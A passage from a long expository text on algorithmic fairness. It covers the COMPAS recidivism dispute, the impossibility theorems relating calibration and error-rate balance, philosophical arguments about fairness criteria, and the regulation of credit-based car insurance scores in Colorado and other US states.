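| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

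ProPublica's case rests on the third and fourth rows, which show that the program's labels fail error-rate balance. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants had a low score.

Northpointe started from the score and asked how often the people it flagged were later arrested. This share, called the predictive value, was nearly the same for the two groups, at 63 and 59 percent, a property known as predictive parity. The company, since renamed Equivant, objects in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters' statistics "did not take into account the different base rates" of Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that the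 scores were also approximately calibrated, in the sense that a score of 7, for example, goes with about the same arrest rate in both groups. It does not mean a 70 percent chance of arrest.

The last row supports Northpointe's position less well, since Black defendants with low scores were rearrested more often than white defendants with low scores. This can happen even if each score is calibrated. White defendants' scores clustered near the bottom of the range, so a white defendant labeled "low" was more likely to have a 1 or a 2 than a Black defendant with the same label.

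Several objections to ProPublica's analysis turned out to matter little. Critics said that a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of crime, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high. Longer criminal records don't explain the whole gap either. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Northpointe also objected to the samples, and ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that one of its other analyses included people with a shorter follow-up because the method takes time into account.

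Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a more serious error in the two-year data. The reporters had applied the two-year cut-off correctly to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, so they kept too many people who had been rearrested. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false-positive rates are unaffected because they count only people with no new arrest.

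### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides used arrests to measure crime, which raises the same question about the target variable as using medical bills to measure illness. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as false positives probably did reoffend but weren't arrested.

This would matter less if police caught everyone equally often. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch three quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second. The arrest rates are then 30 and 20 percent. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as 50 percent riskier on average, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The theorems below hold for any recorded outcome, so they cannot reveal this kind of error.

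### Why calibration rules out equal average scores

The simplest conflict is between calibration within groups and demographic parity. Suppose that a group has 200 members, 100 with a score of 20 percent and 100 with a score of 60 percent. If the scores are calibrated, 20 of the first hundred and 60 of the second will be arrested again. The group's base rate is therefore 80 out of 200, or 40 percent, which is also its average score.

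The same thing happens with any set of scores. With the symbols used earlier, where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the score and $S$ the group,

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid S=s] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid \hat{Y}, S=s] \,\big|\, S=s\big] = E[Y \mid S=s].$$

The first equality holds because, under calibration, each score equals the arrest rate among the group's members who have that score. The second holds because averaging those rates over all the group's members gives the group's base rate. So the average calibrated score in a group equals the group's base rate, and if two groups' base rates differ, their average scores must differ too.

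Better prediction cannot remove this conflict. A perfect forecast would give 1 to everyone who will be rearrested and 0 to everyone else, so each group's average score would still equal its base rate.

### Why equal predictive values produce unequal error rates

ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about a different pair of criteria. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second will later be arrested. The tool has a predictive value of 0.6 in both groups, meaning that 60 percent of the people it flags are later arrested. In both groups, it also fails to flag 40 percent of the people who are later arrested.

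In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60 percent of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false-positive rate of 40 percent. In the other group, 300 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 180 of them. With the same predictive value, it also flags 120 of the 700 people who will have no new arrest, a false-positive rate of about 17 percent.

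Chouldechova put this arithmetic into one equation. Write $p$ for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. Among $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$. Each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms on average. Dividing the false alarms by the $N(1-p)$ people with no new arrest gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

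If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it does differ whenever the base rates do. (The one way out is a tool whose flags are always right, or one that flags no future offenders at all.)

The equation shows how much of the gap ProPublica found follows from the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and miss rate for Black defendants as it had for white ones, its false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38 percent, compared with 23 percent for white defendants. The actual figure was 45 percent because the program also missed a smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white ones.

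A court that dislikes this result has to accept a different disparity between the groups. It could equalise false-positive rates while keeping predictive values equal, but Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who are later arrested. It could instead accept unequal predictive values, for example by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. She suggests this may be better in some cases, although it means treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

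She also shows how the gap affects defendants. If everyone labeled high-risk spends an extra 100 days in jail, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested spend an average of 45 extra days in jail, compared with 23 for white defendants who would not have been rearrested. Predictive parity does not reduce that difference.

### The theorem for scores and its two exceptions

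Courts often see the score itself, not just a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They asked for calibration within groups and two kinds of balance. Among people who will be arrested again, the average score should be the same in both groups, and the same should hold among people who will not be.

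The proof needs only the result about averages. Let $x$ be the average score of people without a new arrest and $y$ the average score of people with one. Balance means that $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. Calibration means that each group's average score is its base rate $p$, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

With a base rate of 50 percent, $x$ must equal $1-y$, and with a base rate of 30 percent, $x$ must equal about 0.43 times $1-y$. Both can hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which means everyone who will have a new arrest scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

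The three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, a given score may fail to meet them. One way to meet them in that case is to give everyone the same score, but a judge could not use that score to tell who is riskier.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's estimates. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would therefore not avoid the conflict, though it would make the error rates much harder to measure.

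### How close a tool can come

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and few people would call a tool unfair because its error rates differed between groups by a tenth of a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that the fairness conditions can nearly hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But the theorem gives little guidance on what counts as close enough.

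Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, put numbers on it. If a court allows differences of up to five percentage points in the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the predictive value, they found many combinations that qualify as long as the base rates are less than 20 points apart. For a variant that uses overall accuracy in place of predictive value, they derived a formula. With a tolerance of $\gamma$ and a gap of $g$ between base rates, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

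$$\frac{4\gamma}{g} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{g^2}.$$

For a 20-point gap, the figure is 75 percent at a tolerance of five points and 19 percent at a tolerance of one point. It includes useless tools as well as useful ones. A coin toss, for example, has the same error rates for every group.

Chouldechova's equation shows that a five-point tolerance was possible in Broward County, where the base rates were 12 points apart. If the results for white defendants stayed as they were, a predictive value of 64 percent, a miss rate of 53 percent and a false-positive rate of 28 percent for Black defendants would put all three measures within five points of those for white defendants. Compared with COMPAS's actual results, about 300 fewer Black defendants would get a false alarm, but the program would miss about 470 more who went on to a new arrest. A county might reasonably accept or refuse that exchange.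 The five-point tolerance is also a choice, and it would still allow 500 more false alarms in one group than in the other for every 10,000 people in each group with no new arrest.

Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real data sets with 16 outcomes to predict. They searched for lists of people to select that met the limits on all three measures when 30 percent of the selections were wrong. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where rural and urban pupils' base rates were 12 points apart, they found lists of almost every size. For a diabetes test in Bangladesh, where the gap between women and men was 45 points, they found only lists that selected 5 to 10 percent of patients. On another Ukrainian exam, no list worked even though the gap between boys and girls was only 6 points, apparently because the outcome was rare.

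The search used the true outcomes to build these lists. It shows that an acceptable list exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find it. The result still contradicts the common misreading of the theorems that a developer must pick one criterion and ignore the rest.

### Prediction error sets the size of the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured what remains when a score cannot satisfy every criterion. They assume that the score is calibrated for the whole population, though perhaps not within each group. Let $C$ be the average gap in arrest rates between Black and white people with the same score, and $B$ the average gap in scores between Black and white people with the same outcome. Both averages give more weight to large categories in which both groups are well represented. If $S = 1$ stands for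 Black defendants, then

$$B + C = \text{MSE} \times \big(P(S=1 \mid Y=1) - P(S=1 \mid Y=0)\big),$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the score. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows at once, because $B$ and $C$ can both be zero only if the error is zero or the two groups are equally common among people with and without a new arrest, which happens when the base rates are equal.

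In ProPublica's counts, 62 percent of all defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest, as did 32 percent of those with a low score. Using these rates as the predicted probabilities for the two labels gives a mean squared error of 0.226. With that error, and with Black defendants making up 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without, $B$ and $C$ must total about 0.026. Unequal scores for people with the same outcome account for 56 percent of this total, and unequal arrest rates for people with the same label account for the other 44 percent. On these coarse labels, COMPAS was further from calibration than Northpointe suggested in its defence.

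The identity also explains why such tools are frustrating to repair. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to the other, and a repair that reduces accuracy increases the total. In experiments on COMPAS and other data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods improving one measure tended to worsen another. They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together.

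That conclusion needs two qualifications. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so the total can be near zero even when each group suffers a large injustice. The identity also doesn't cover demographic parity. An insurer that charges every driver 500 when one group costs 400 per driver and the other costs 600 gives up accuracy to achieve parity, and better predictions would not remove that trade-off.

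### Fairness checklists and hard-to-predict groups

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria is enough for a regulator to show that a tool is fair, where each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups. The groups can match on every quantity in the list and still differ in their data, in which case there is some other quantity on which they do not match. For example, two groups of defendants might have the same average age and the same average number of earlier arrests, while one contains more people with very long records. This can happen even when base rates are equal.

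The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests. Under it, any difference in data between two groups counts as a possible unfairness, and many such differences harm nobody. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that the best-chosen criteria leave less undetected as more are added. In the COMPAS data, two criteria left too little undetected to measure. A regulator can reasonably take the theorem as a warning against treating a passed checklist as proof of fairness.

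They also prove that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, calibration and equal error rates. The proof for demographic parity and equal error rates is short. If people with the same outcome are equally likely to get a high score in either group, the group with the higher rate of future arrests will have a higher rate of high scores, which violates demographic parity, unless the scores are unrelated to arrests.

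Inequality can arise even without competing criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) examines why a single measure, average error, might differ between groups. One reason is that some people's outcomes are harder to predict. If the best possible error rate is 30 percent for one group and 10 percent for another, a developer can equalise the rates only by making predictions worse for the second group. Error can also differ because small groups supply less data, or because a simple model cannot represent a pattern that holds only in one group. Than's result on limited data concerns the worst case, so it rules out a fairness guarantee that holds for every problem but does not show that any particular tool must be unfair.

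### When people respond to the rule

All these results take the base rates as given. But base rates may change if people respond to the consequences they expect, and equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the theorem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) uses this response to satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity. In the paper's model, an authority first equalizes the error rates by adjusting its classifier, partly by randomizing decisions. It then changes the penalties until both groups break the rule equally often.

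A fine of 100 might be enough to keep speeding down to 10 percent of drivers in one town, while another town needs a fine of 200. With those fines, the base rates of speeding are equal, so a speed camera with equal error rates in both towns will also have equal predictive values. But a ticket will cost twice as much in the second town.

Penn and Patty acknowledge this drawback and show that in some circumstances the penalties can also be equal. Where they cannot, the method would be hard to defend in a criminal court, since it would punish people more harshly for belonging to a group that responds less to punishment. The method also depends on people being able to choose the outcome, so it would not suit a risk like kidney failure, which people cannot avoid just because their insurance premium is higher.

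### Which results apply to insurance premiums

The result about averages also applies to insurance, because the proof does not require a yes-or-no outcome. If premiums are calibrated within groups, each group's average premium equals its average cost, so groups with different average costs must pay different average premiums. This is the simplest form of the conflict between actuarial fairness and solidarity.

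Chouldechova's equation applies when an insurer uses a prediction to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse an applicant or investigate a claim. It does not apply to a premium, because a price is neither a false positive nor a false negative.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies when a loss can take only two values, as in the example where every crash costs 4,000. An insurer that prices by distance charges each driver 300 or 700, and these prices are calibrated within groups. Among drivers who do not crash, the low-cost group pays 392 on average and the high-cost group pays 591. Other calibrated prices could close that gap, but there would then be a gap among drivers who do crash, unless the insurer knew in advance who they were.

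Real losses vary in size, and the theorem can fail when they do. Elzayn and Goldin construct an exception, illustrated here with insurance prices. Losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and the insurer knows only whether each person's loss will be above or below 500. It charges 750 for a loss above 500 and 250 for a loss below. One group makes up nine tenths of the people with large losses and one tenth of those with small ones, so its members cost 700 on average and everyone else 300. Calibration holds because people who pay the same price have the same average loss in both groups, and balance holds because people with the same loss pay the same price. Both hold even though the groups' average costs differ and the predictions are far from perfect.

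No insurer has information like that. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the size of the loss and the average premium rises no faster than the loss. The second condition is easy to meet in ordinary insurance, where luck determines most of what happens in a year. In the example above, drivers who crash cost 4,000 more than those who do not, but had paid only 91 more on average. The first condition could fail if, for example, one group had more of both the smallest and the largest claims. The conflict probably survives in most markets, but an insurer cannot cite the 2016 theorem as proof. Greater accuracy also does not always reduce the total unfairness when losses vary in size.

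### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

The theorems are a problem only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria, and the philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that it does not. He imagines people who each carry a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A machine reads only the markings and predicts heads for everyone whose coin is more likely to land heads than tails. Hedden says that nobody could call the machine unfair.

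Suppose these people are now in two rooms. In the first, half the coins have a 90 percent chance of landing heads and half have a 10 percent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. (These figures simplify Hedden's.) Half of all tosses in each room will be heads, so the base rates are equal. But among people whose coins land tails, the machine will have wrongly predicted heads for 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. Its predictive values are 90 and 60 percent. The machine therefore fails error-rate balance and predictive parity, even though it treats everyone exactly as their coin warrants. Here it predicts heads for half the people in each room, but with Hedden's own figures those shares differ, so demographic parity fails too. Of the main criteria, only calibration within groups remains, and Hedden does not claim to have proved that fairness requires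 even that.

The best reply to Hedden is that his example uses marked coins, whereas a COMPAS score comes from a questionnaire and a criminal record, and the record depends on where police patrol. Fröhlich and Williamson's argument about reference classes makes the difference larger, because on their view there is no true individual chance for the score to match. Hedden can answer that the injustice then lies in the policing or the data, not in the unequal error rates themselves. That seems right but limited. His example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but they are still a useful reason to examine the data.

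The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role. She argued in 2020 that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness concerns what the judge does to them. A court that detains people has to decide how many false positives it will accept to avoid one false negative, so Hellman compares the ratio of the two across racial groups. ProPublica's counts give about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. This looks as though the court cares less about wrongly jailing people when they are Black.

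But a single cut-off can produce very different ratios without anyone caring less about one group. When the car insurer flags everyone who drives a lot, it raises 3.7 false alarms per miss in the low-cost group and 33 in the high-cost group, because more people in the high-cost group drive a lot. Hellman answers that an unequal ratio suggests unfairness without proving it. Her position is sensible, and closer to Hedden's than their conclusions suggest. They still disagree about who has to explain the difference. Hellman thinks a court with ratios like those in Broward County owes defendants an explanation, and that citing base rates may not be enough if they reflect earlier injustice.

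### Calibration as a standard for insurers

Hedden's argument rules out rival criteria but gives no positive reason to want calibration. Some writers on the ethics of insurance offer one for private insurance, assuming that customers share luck but owe one another no further subsidy. On that assumption, demographic parity goes too far, because it makes a low-cost group pay for a high-cost one. Balance between people with the same losses would make even less sense, because people buy insurance so that what they pay will not depend on whether they crash, and a driver who does not crash has no complaint about having paid.

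Customers can complain if they get a worse deal for the same money, as when women pay the same premium as men but get back less on average. These writers therefore require that, among people who pay the same premium, average claims be the same across groups. This requirement is slightly weaker than calibration within groups because it allows premiums to exceed average claims to cover expenses and profit. An insurer can test it from its own accounts, even though it can never observe anyone's true risk. However, a test that finds no difference may have included too few customers to detect one.

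The weakness of this standard is that an insurer can pass by charging the groups different premiums. If every woman pays 400 and every man 600, no man and woman pay the same premium, so there is nothing to compare. Race-based life insurance would pass in the same way. Defenders can reply that the standard tests for a hidden disadvantage among people who pay the same, and that a separate rule must decide which characteristics an insurer may use. But Denuit and colleagues proved that insurers generally cannot meet the standard for men and women where the law bans pricing by sex. A legislature that passes such a ban has rejected the assumption that customers owe each other no subsidy, so the argument for the standard no longer applies to sex. Discrimination-free prices also fail the standard because they average over sex.

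### Whether the theorems ask too narrow a question

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objected in 2022 to the way both sides frame the dispute. The theorems concern a single decision, with fixed base rates and consequences. Green asks why the base rates differ and why a high score should lead to jail. A government could reduce the inequalities that lead to more arrests in one group. It could also use high scores to offer defendants a ride to court or help finding work, in which case a false positive would do them little harm. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are already used to direct support in this way, and she excludes them from her analysis of penalties.

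The theorem would still hold in Green's example, but less would depend on it. However, a judge cannot change the housing market or the bail laws, and still has to release or detain each defendant. Support can also be scarce. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with high scores received extra nursing, and the error harmed sick patients whose scores were too low. A government that used COMPAS to allocate support would also have to worry about false negatives.

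In his strongest answer, Green argues persuasively that judges are not the only people making choices. Legislators decide whether an arrest for a minor offence can lead to detention at all, and a debate about the right error rate can distract them from that decision. His proposals are also consistent with the mathematics, since narrowing the gap in base rates reduces the conflict between the criteria. But as long as a gap remains and the decisions still do harm, someone has to choose between the criteria.

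### What the theorems settle for a court

If arrest rates differ between groups, no seller can supply a county with a risk tool that is exactly calibrated within each group and also has exactly balanced scores, unless it predicts perfectly. The county can ask for both within a stated tolerance. Or it can ask for a calibrated score and set different cut-offs for different groups, if it is willing to defend them.

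The theorems show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a fault in the software, because any imperfect tool with the same predictive value and miss rate for both groups would have produced a gap in false positives. They do not settle the dispute in Northpointe's favor, because they don't address whether arrests are a fair measure of crime or how bad it is to jail someone who would have done nothing wrong. Among defendants with a medium or high COMPAS score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest in the next two years. Northpointe could cite the similarity of these rates, but a judge also has to decide whether a label that is wrong that often justifies keeping anyone in jail.

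## Car insurance, credit scores and tests for racial proxies

American car insurers do not ask about race, but most check how well their customers have handled debt. A credit-based insurance score turns a person's credit history into a number that predicts how much they will claim, not whether they will pay their premium. Congress ordered a study of these scores from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency. The study, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), lists the usual inputs: late payments, bankruptcies, how close people are to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, the age of their accounts, and the types of loan they have. Insurers began using the scores in the mid-1990s, and by 2007 all the major car insurers did.

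Credit scores can affect premiums more than driving records do. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports collected more than 2 billion price quotes and told Colorado legislators that drivers in the state with a clean record and poor credit paid $2,773 a year on average, while those with excellent credit and a drink-driving conviction paid $1,632 (Colorado General Assembly, *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted*, 2021). Consumer Reports also objected that credit reports contain many mistakes, citing a 2012 federal study in which about one consumer in five had an error in at least one report and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to raise the cost of a car loan.

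Even with those errors, the scores predict claims well. After allowing for factors such as age and driving history, the FTC found that customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 2.2 times as much as those in the highest tenth in claims for injuries to other people, and twice as much in claims for collision damage.

### A prediction without an explanation

The FTC considered several reasons why credit history might predict claims but found too little evidence to choose between them. One is that people who are careful with money may also drive carefully. Another is that people without savings may file claims for small dents that others would repair at their own expense.

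The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how state policymakers dealt with this gap in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers told them that a factor is fair to use if it predicts losses. Many policymakers also wanted to know why it predicted losses, because they needed a reason to think that people with bad credit deserved to pay more. A surcharge seemed acceptable to them if bad credit came from irresponsibility, but not if it came from illness, divorce or the loss of a job. Many states therefore let insurers keep using credit scores but made exceptions for people whose credit had suffered because of such events.

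Whether such an exception costs other customers anything depends on why credit scores predict claims, which nobody knows. If the score measures carefulness, it is misleading for a careful person who fell ill, and ignoring it makes their price more accurate. If it measures a lack of savings, someone who has just lost a job may be as likely to claim as the score predicts, and other customers will pay for the exception. The policymakers Kiviat studied applied the principle that people should bear only the risks they control, without knowing which risk the score measures.

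### How much of the score's effect comes from race

Congress had asked the FTC whether the scores work as a proxy for race. The FTC's researchers used policies from 2000 and 2001, supplied by five companies with 27 percent of the market, according to the trade news site insideARM. The researchers obtained most customers' race or ethnicity from Social Security records.

The researchers found that the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so the scores did not predict claims only because they revealed race. But a score can have an effect of its own and still pick up some of the effect of race, as the builder's occupation did in the earlier example, where it added 40 to the expected cost but 200 to the premium. To measure how much of the effect of race the scores picked up, the researchers estimated the effect of the score without race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income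 in the model, and then with them. They used each estimate to predict every customer's claims.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the group's median score among all customers (percentile) | 23rd | 32nd | 54th | 52nd |
| Change in predicted claims when the model uses scores | +10% | +4.2% | −1.6% | −4.9% |
| The same change, with the score's effect estimated alongside race, ethnicity and income | +8.9% | +3.5% | −1.4% | −4.8% |
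| Claims paid per $100 of premium | $80 | $81 | $62 | $67 |

For Black customers, 1.1 points of the 10 percent increase, or about a ninth, came from the score standing in for race and the other variables. For Hispanic customers, the share was a sixth. This proxy effect was absent in cover for damage to other people's property and largest in cover for theft and similar losses, where the FTC lacked a good measure of local risk. Some ordinary rating factors had proportionally similar proxy effects. For example, the researchers' own measure of local accident risk raised predicted claims for Black customers by 5.4 percent without the controls and 4.7 percent with them.

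The FTC concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race. Consumer groups thought its other findings about race were more important, and in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of downplaying them. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data.

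The FTC's critics and defenders were partly arguing about different numbers. People who object only to proxies should care about the 1.1 points, which a method like the discrimination-free price would remove. That method would leave most of the full 10 percent, which matters to people who think Black drivers should not pay more on average. The last row of the table complicates their complaint, because Black and Hispanic customers received more in claims per dollar of premium than white customers did. Insurers were not yet applying scores to most existing customers in those years, so wider use would probably have narrowed this difference.

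The FTC also tried to build a score that would predict claims equally well with smaller gaps between groups. It started with 180 credit variables and chose the 15 that predicted claims best. Controlling for race, ethnicity and income during the selection changed only two of the 15, and the gaps stayed almost the same. The gaps for Black and Hispanic customers also remained when the researchers built a score from white customers' data alone. The researchers then avoided variables that differed greatly by race, which removed everything directly related to late payment. That cut the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth of scores from 27 to 14 percent, but the new score predicted claims much less accurately.

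A state can instead ban the scores, as California, Hawaii and Massachusetts had done by 2021. Such a ban may be easier to sustain than equal prices for life insurance were in the 1880s. Most states require drivers to have insurance, so careful drivers cannot easily leave the market. Insurers also see a customer's score only after the customer applies, which makes it harder to avoid people with bad credit. The FTC found that the share of drivers who had to use state-run insurance of last resort changed over time in nearly the same way in states with and without scores.

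### What Colorado's law forbids

Colorado regulates the results of using credit scores instead of banning them. Its *Senate Bill 21-169*, signed in July 2021, covers any outside data that insurers use to supplement their traditional information. Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. The law applies to marketing and claims handling as well as prices.

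It forbids insurers to use such data, or models that contain them, in a way that unfairly discriminates. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a listed characteristic, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. This resembles disparate impact, the US legal idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Here the main justification is that a group's higher premiums match its higher costs, so the law does not require demographic parity.

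"Reasonable correlation" could still mean at least two things. A regulator might compare each group's premiums with its claims. The five insurers would pass that test on the FTC's figures, because Black customers received $80 in claims per $100 of premium and white customers $62. Or the regulator might ask whether each variable raises a group's premiums by more than that variable's own connection with losses justifies. The 1.1 points would then count against the credit score. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told legislators that the definition also lacked a threshold for how large a difference must be to matter. It cited employment law, where a group's hiring rate can usually fall to four fifths of another's before the difference counts as discriminatory.

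Legislators also argued about which groups to protect. In the May 2021 testimony, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition complained that the Senate had added gender identity to the bill and removed disability, and it offered full support only if disability was restored. The final law lists both, along with race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation and gender expression. It does not list income, although Consumer Reports had backed the bill partly to protect people on low incomes. The bill remained contentious, with final votes of 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

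### Rules without a test

The law left the details to the state's regulator, the Colorado Division of Insurance. Its first regulation, in force since November 2023, told life insurers how to govern their use of outside data and models. In August 2025 the division extended the regulation to private car insurance and health plans, effective 15 October (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Notice of Adoption*). From July 2026, car and health insurers must be able to show that they comply, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the requirements as comprehensive, but race is the only characteristic they cover from the law's longer list. They do not yet cover disability, which the disability coalition had succeeded in getting into the law. Starting with race is practical because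 names and addresses allow a rough guess at it but reveal very little about disability or sexual orientation.

The regulation also requires insurers to report each year on how they have tested their models for discrimination, but the Colorado Division of Insurance has not said what test to use. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from this part of their reports for 2024 and 2025 and said the division would expect the information after that. In June 2026, nearly five years after the governor signed the law, the division reissued the bulletin without that deadline. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that life, car and health insurers need not describe any quantitative testing until the division adopts a rule for their type of insurance.

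The division had published a draft test for life insurance in 2023. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) explains its steps. An insurer would estimate how premiums differ by race, perhaps after allowing for a few approved factors. Any statistically significant difference would have to be smaller than 5 percent of the average premium. This comes close to conditional demographic parity, with a tolerance. A separate test would look for individual variables that stand in for race.

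When the division prepared to collect data from car insurers, the American Academy of Actuaries objected that nobody can identify unfair discrimination by analysing premiums "independent from losses", meaning without data on claims (*Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call*, 2025). That is correct under the law's definition, which permits price differences that match costs. The actuaries also explained that comparing premiums with claims is difficult because injury claims can take years to settle, one policy may cover several cars and drivers, and two companies can express the same price difference in different ways. For example, one company may multiply its base price by 0.8 for drivers with some feature and by 1 for the rest, while another uses 1 and 1.25, which gives the same ratio.

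The public may never see much of the evidence. Colorado's law treats insurers' submissions as trade secrets, keeps them out of private lawsuits, and lets the regulator publish data only in aggregated or anonymous form.

### Other states and the federal government

Regulators can reach opposite conclusions about the same variable. In the Colorado hearing, the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, cited New Jersey's 2008 finding that one insurer's use of education and occupation was actuarially valid. One group of occupations had about 15 percent fewer claims than average and another had 25 percent more. New York restricted both factors in 2017 because insurers had not shown that these factors were related to how people drive. Like the policymakers in Kiviat's study, New York wanted a reason for the difference in claims, which New Jersey had accepted without one.

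New York's financial regulator then proposed guidance on insurers' use of models and outside data in January 2024 and issued a final version that July. Huang and Hooker note that, in the proposal, the regulator asked insurers to identify which variables cause differences between groups and to show that none serves as an unlawful proxy. The proposal listed several statistics but did not say whether insurers should allow for legitimate risk factors before calculating them, so an insurer could choose between demographic parity and conditional demographic parity. Connecticut has relied more on declarations, and since 2024 its regulator has required insurers based in the state to certify each year that they follow its guidance on AI.

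Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California has asked insurers to explain by 30 December 2026 how they use and oversee AI. The state's regulator will use the answers to decide whether new safeguards are needed.

The federal government has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and asked the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state versions. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. These changes do not cancel Colorado's law. Since 1945 Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states, so the choice of a fairness test for car insurance was already mainly theirs.

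### The coefficient-shift test in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied two such tests to 34 Illinois car insurers. They used quotes that ProPublica and Consumer Reports collected for a 2017 investigation, which found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more than drivers in white areas with similar risk. The quotes differed only by company and postcode. The customer was always a 30-year-old woman who taught at a school, had excellent credit and no accidents, and drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 of 923 postcodes where at least half the population was non-white, quotes averaged $482 a year, 35 percent more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's figures for average claims per insured car were only 12 percent higher in those postcodes.

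The first test looks for proxies with the same method as the FTC, by checking whether a variable's effect shrinks when the model includes race. Let $P$ be the price, $Z$ the suspected proxy, $L$ the legitimate factors and $S$ the group. The test compares $\phi$ with $\phi'$ in

$$P = \mu + \phi Z + \gamma L + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P = \mu' + \phi' Z + \kappa S + \gamma' L + \varepsilon'.$$

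The difference $\phi - \phi'$ equals $\kappa\delta$, where $\kappa$ is the price gap between the groups in the second model and $\delta$ measures how closely group membership follows $Z$. The same formula gave the proxy effect of occupation in the example with builders and nurses.

Huang and Hooker's main contribution concerns the uncertainty of that difference. The usual practice, as they describe it, treats the two estimates as independent and adds their variances. But both come from the same quotes, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and most of the error cancels when one subtracts them. The correct variance is

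$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi - \hat\phi') = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi, \hat\phi').$$

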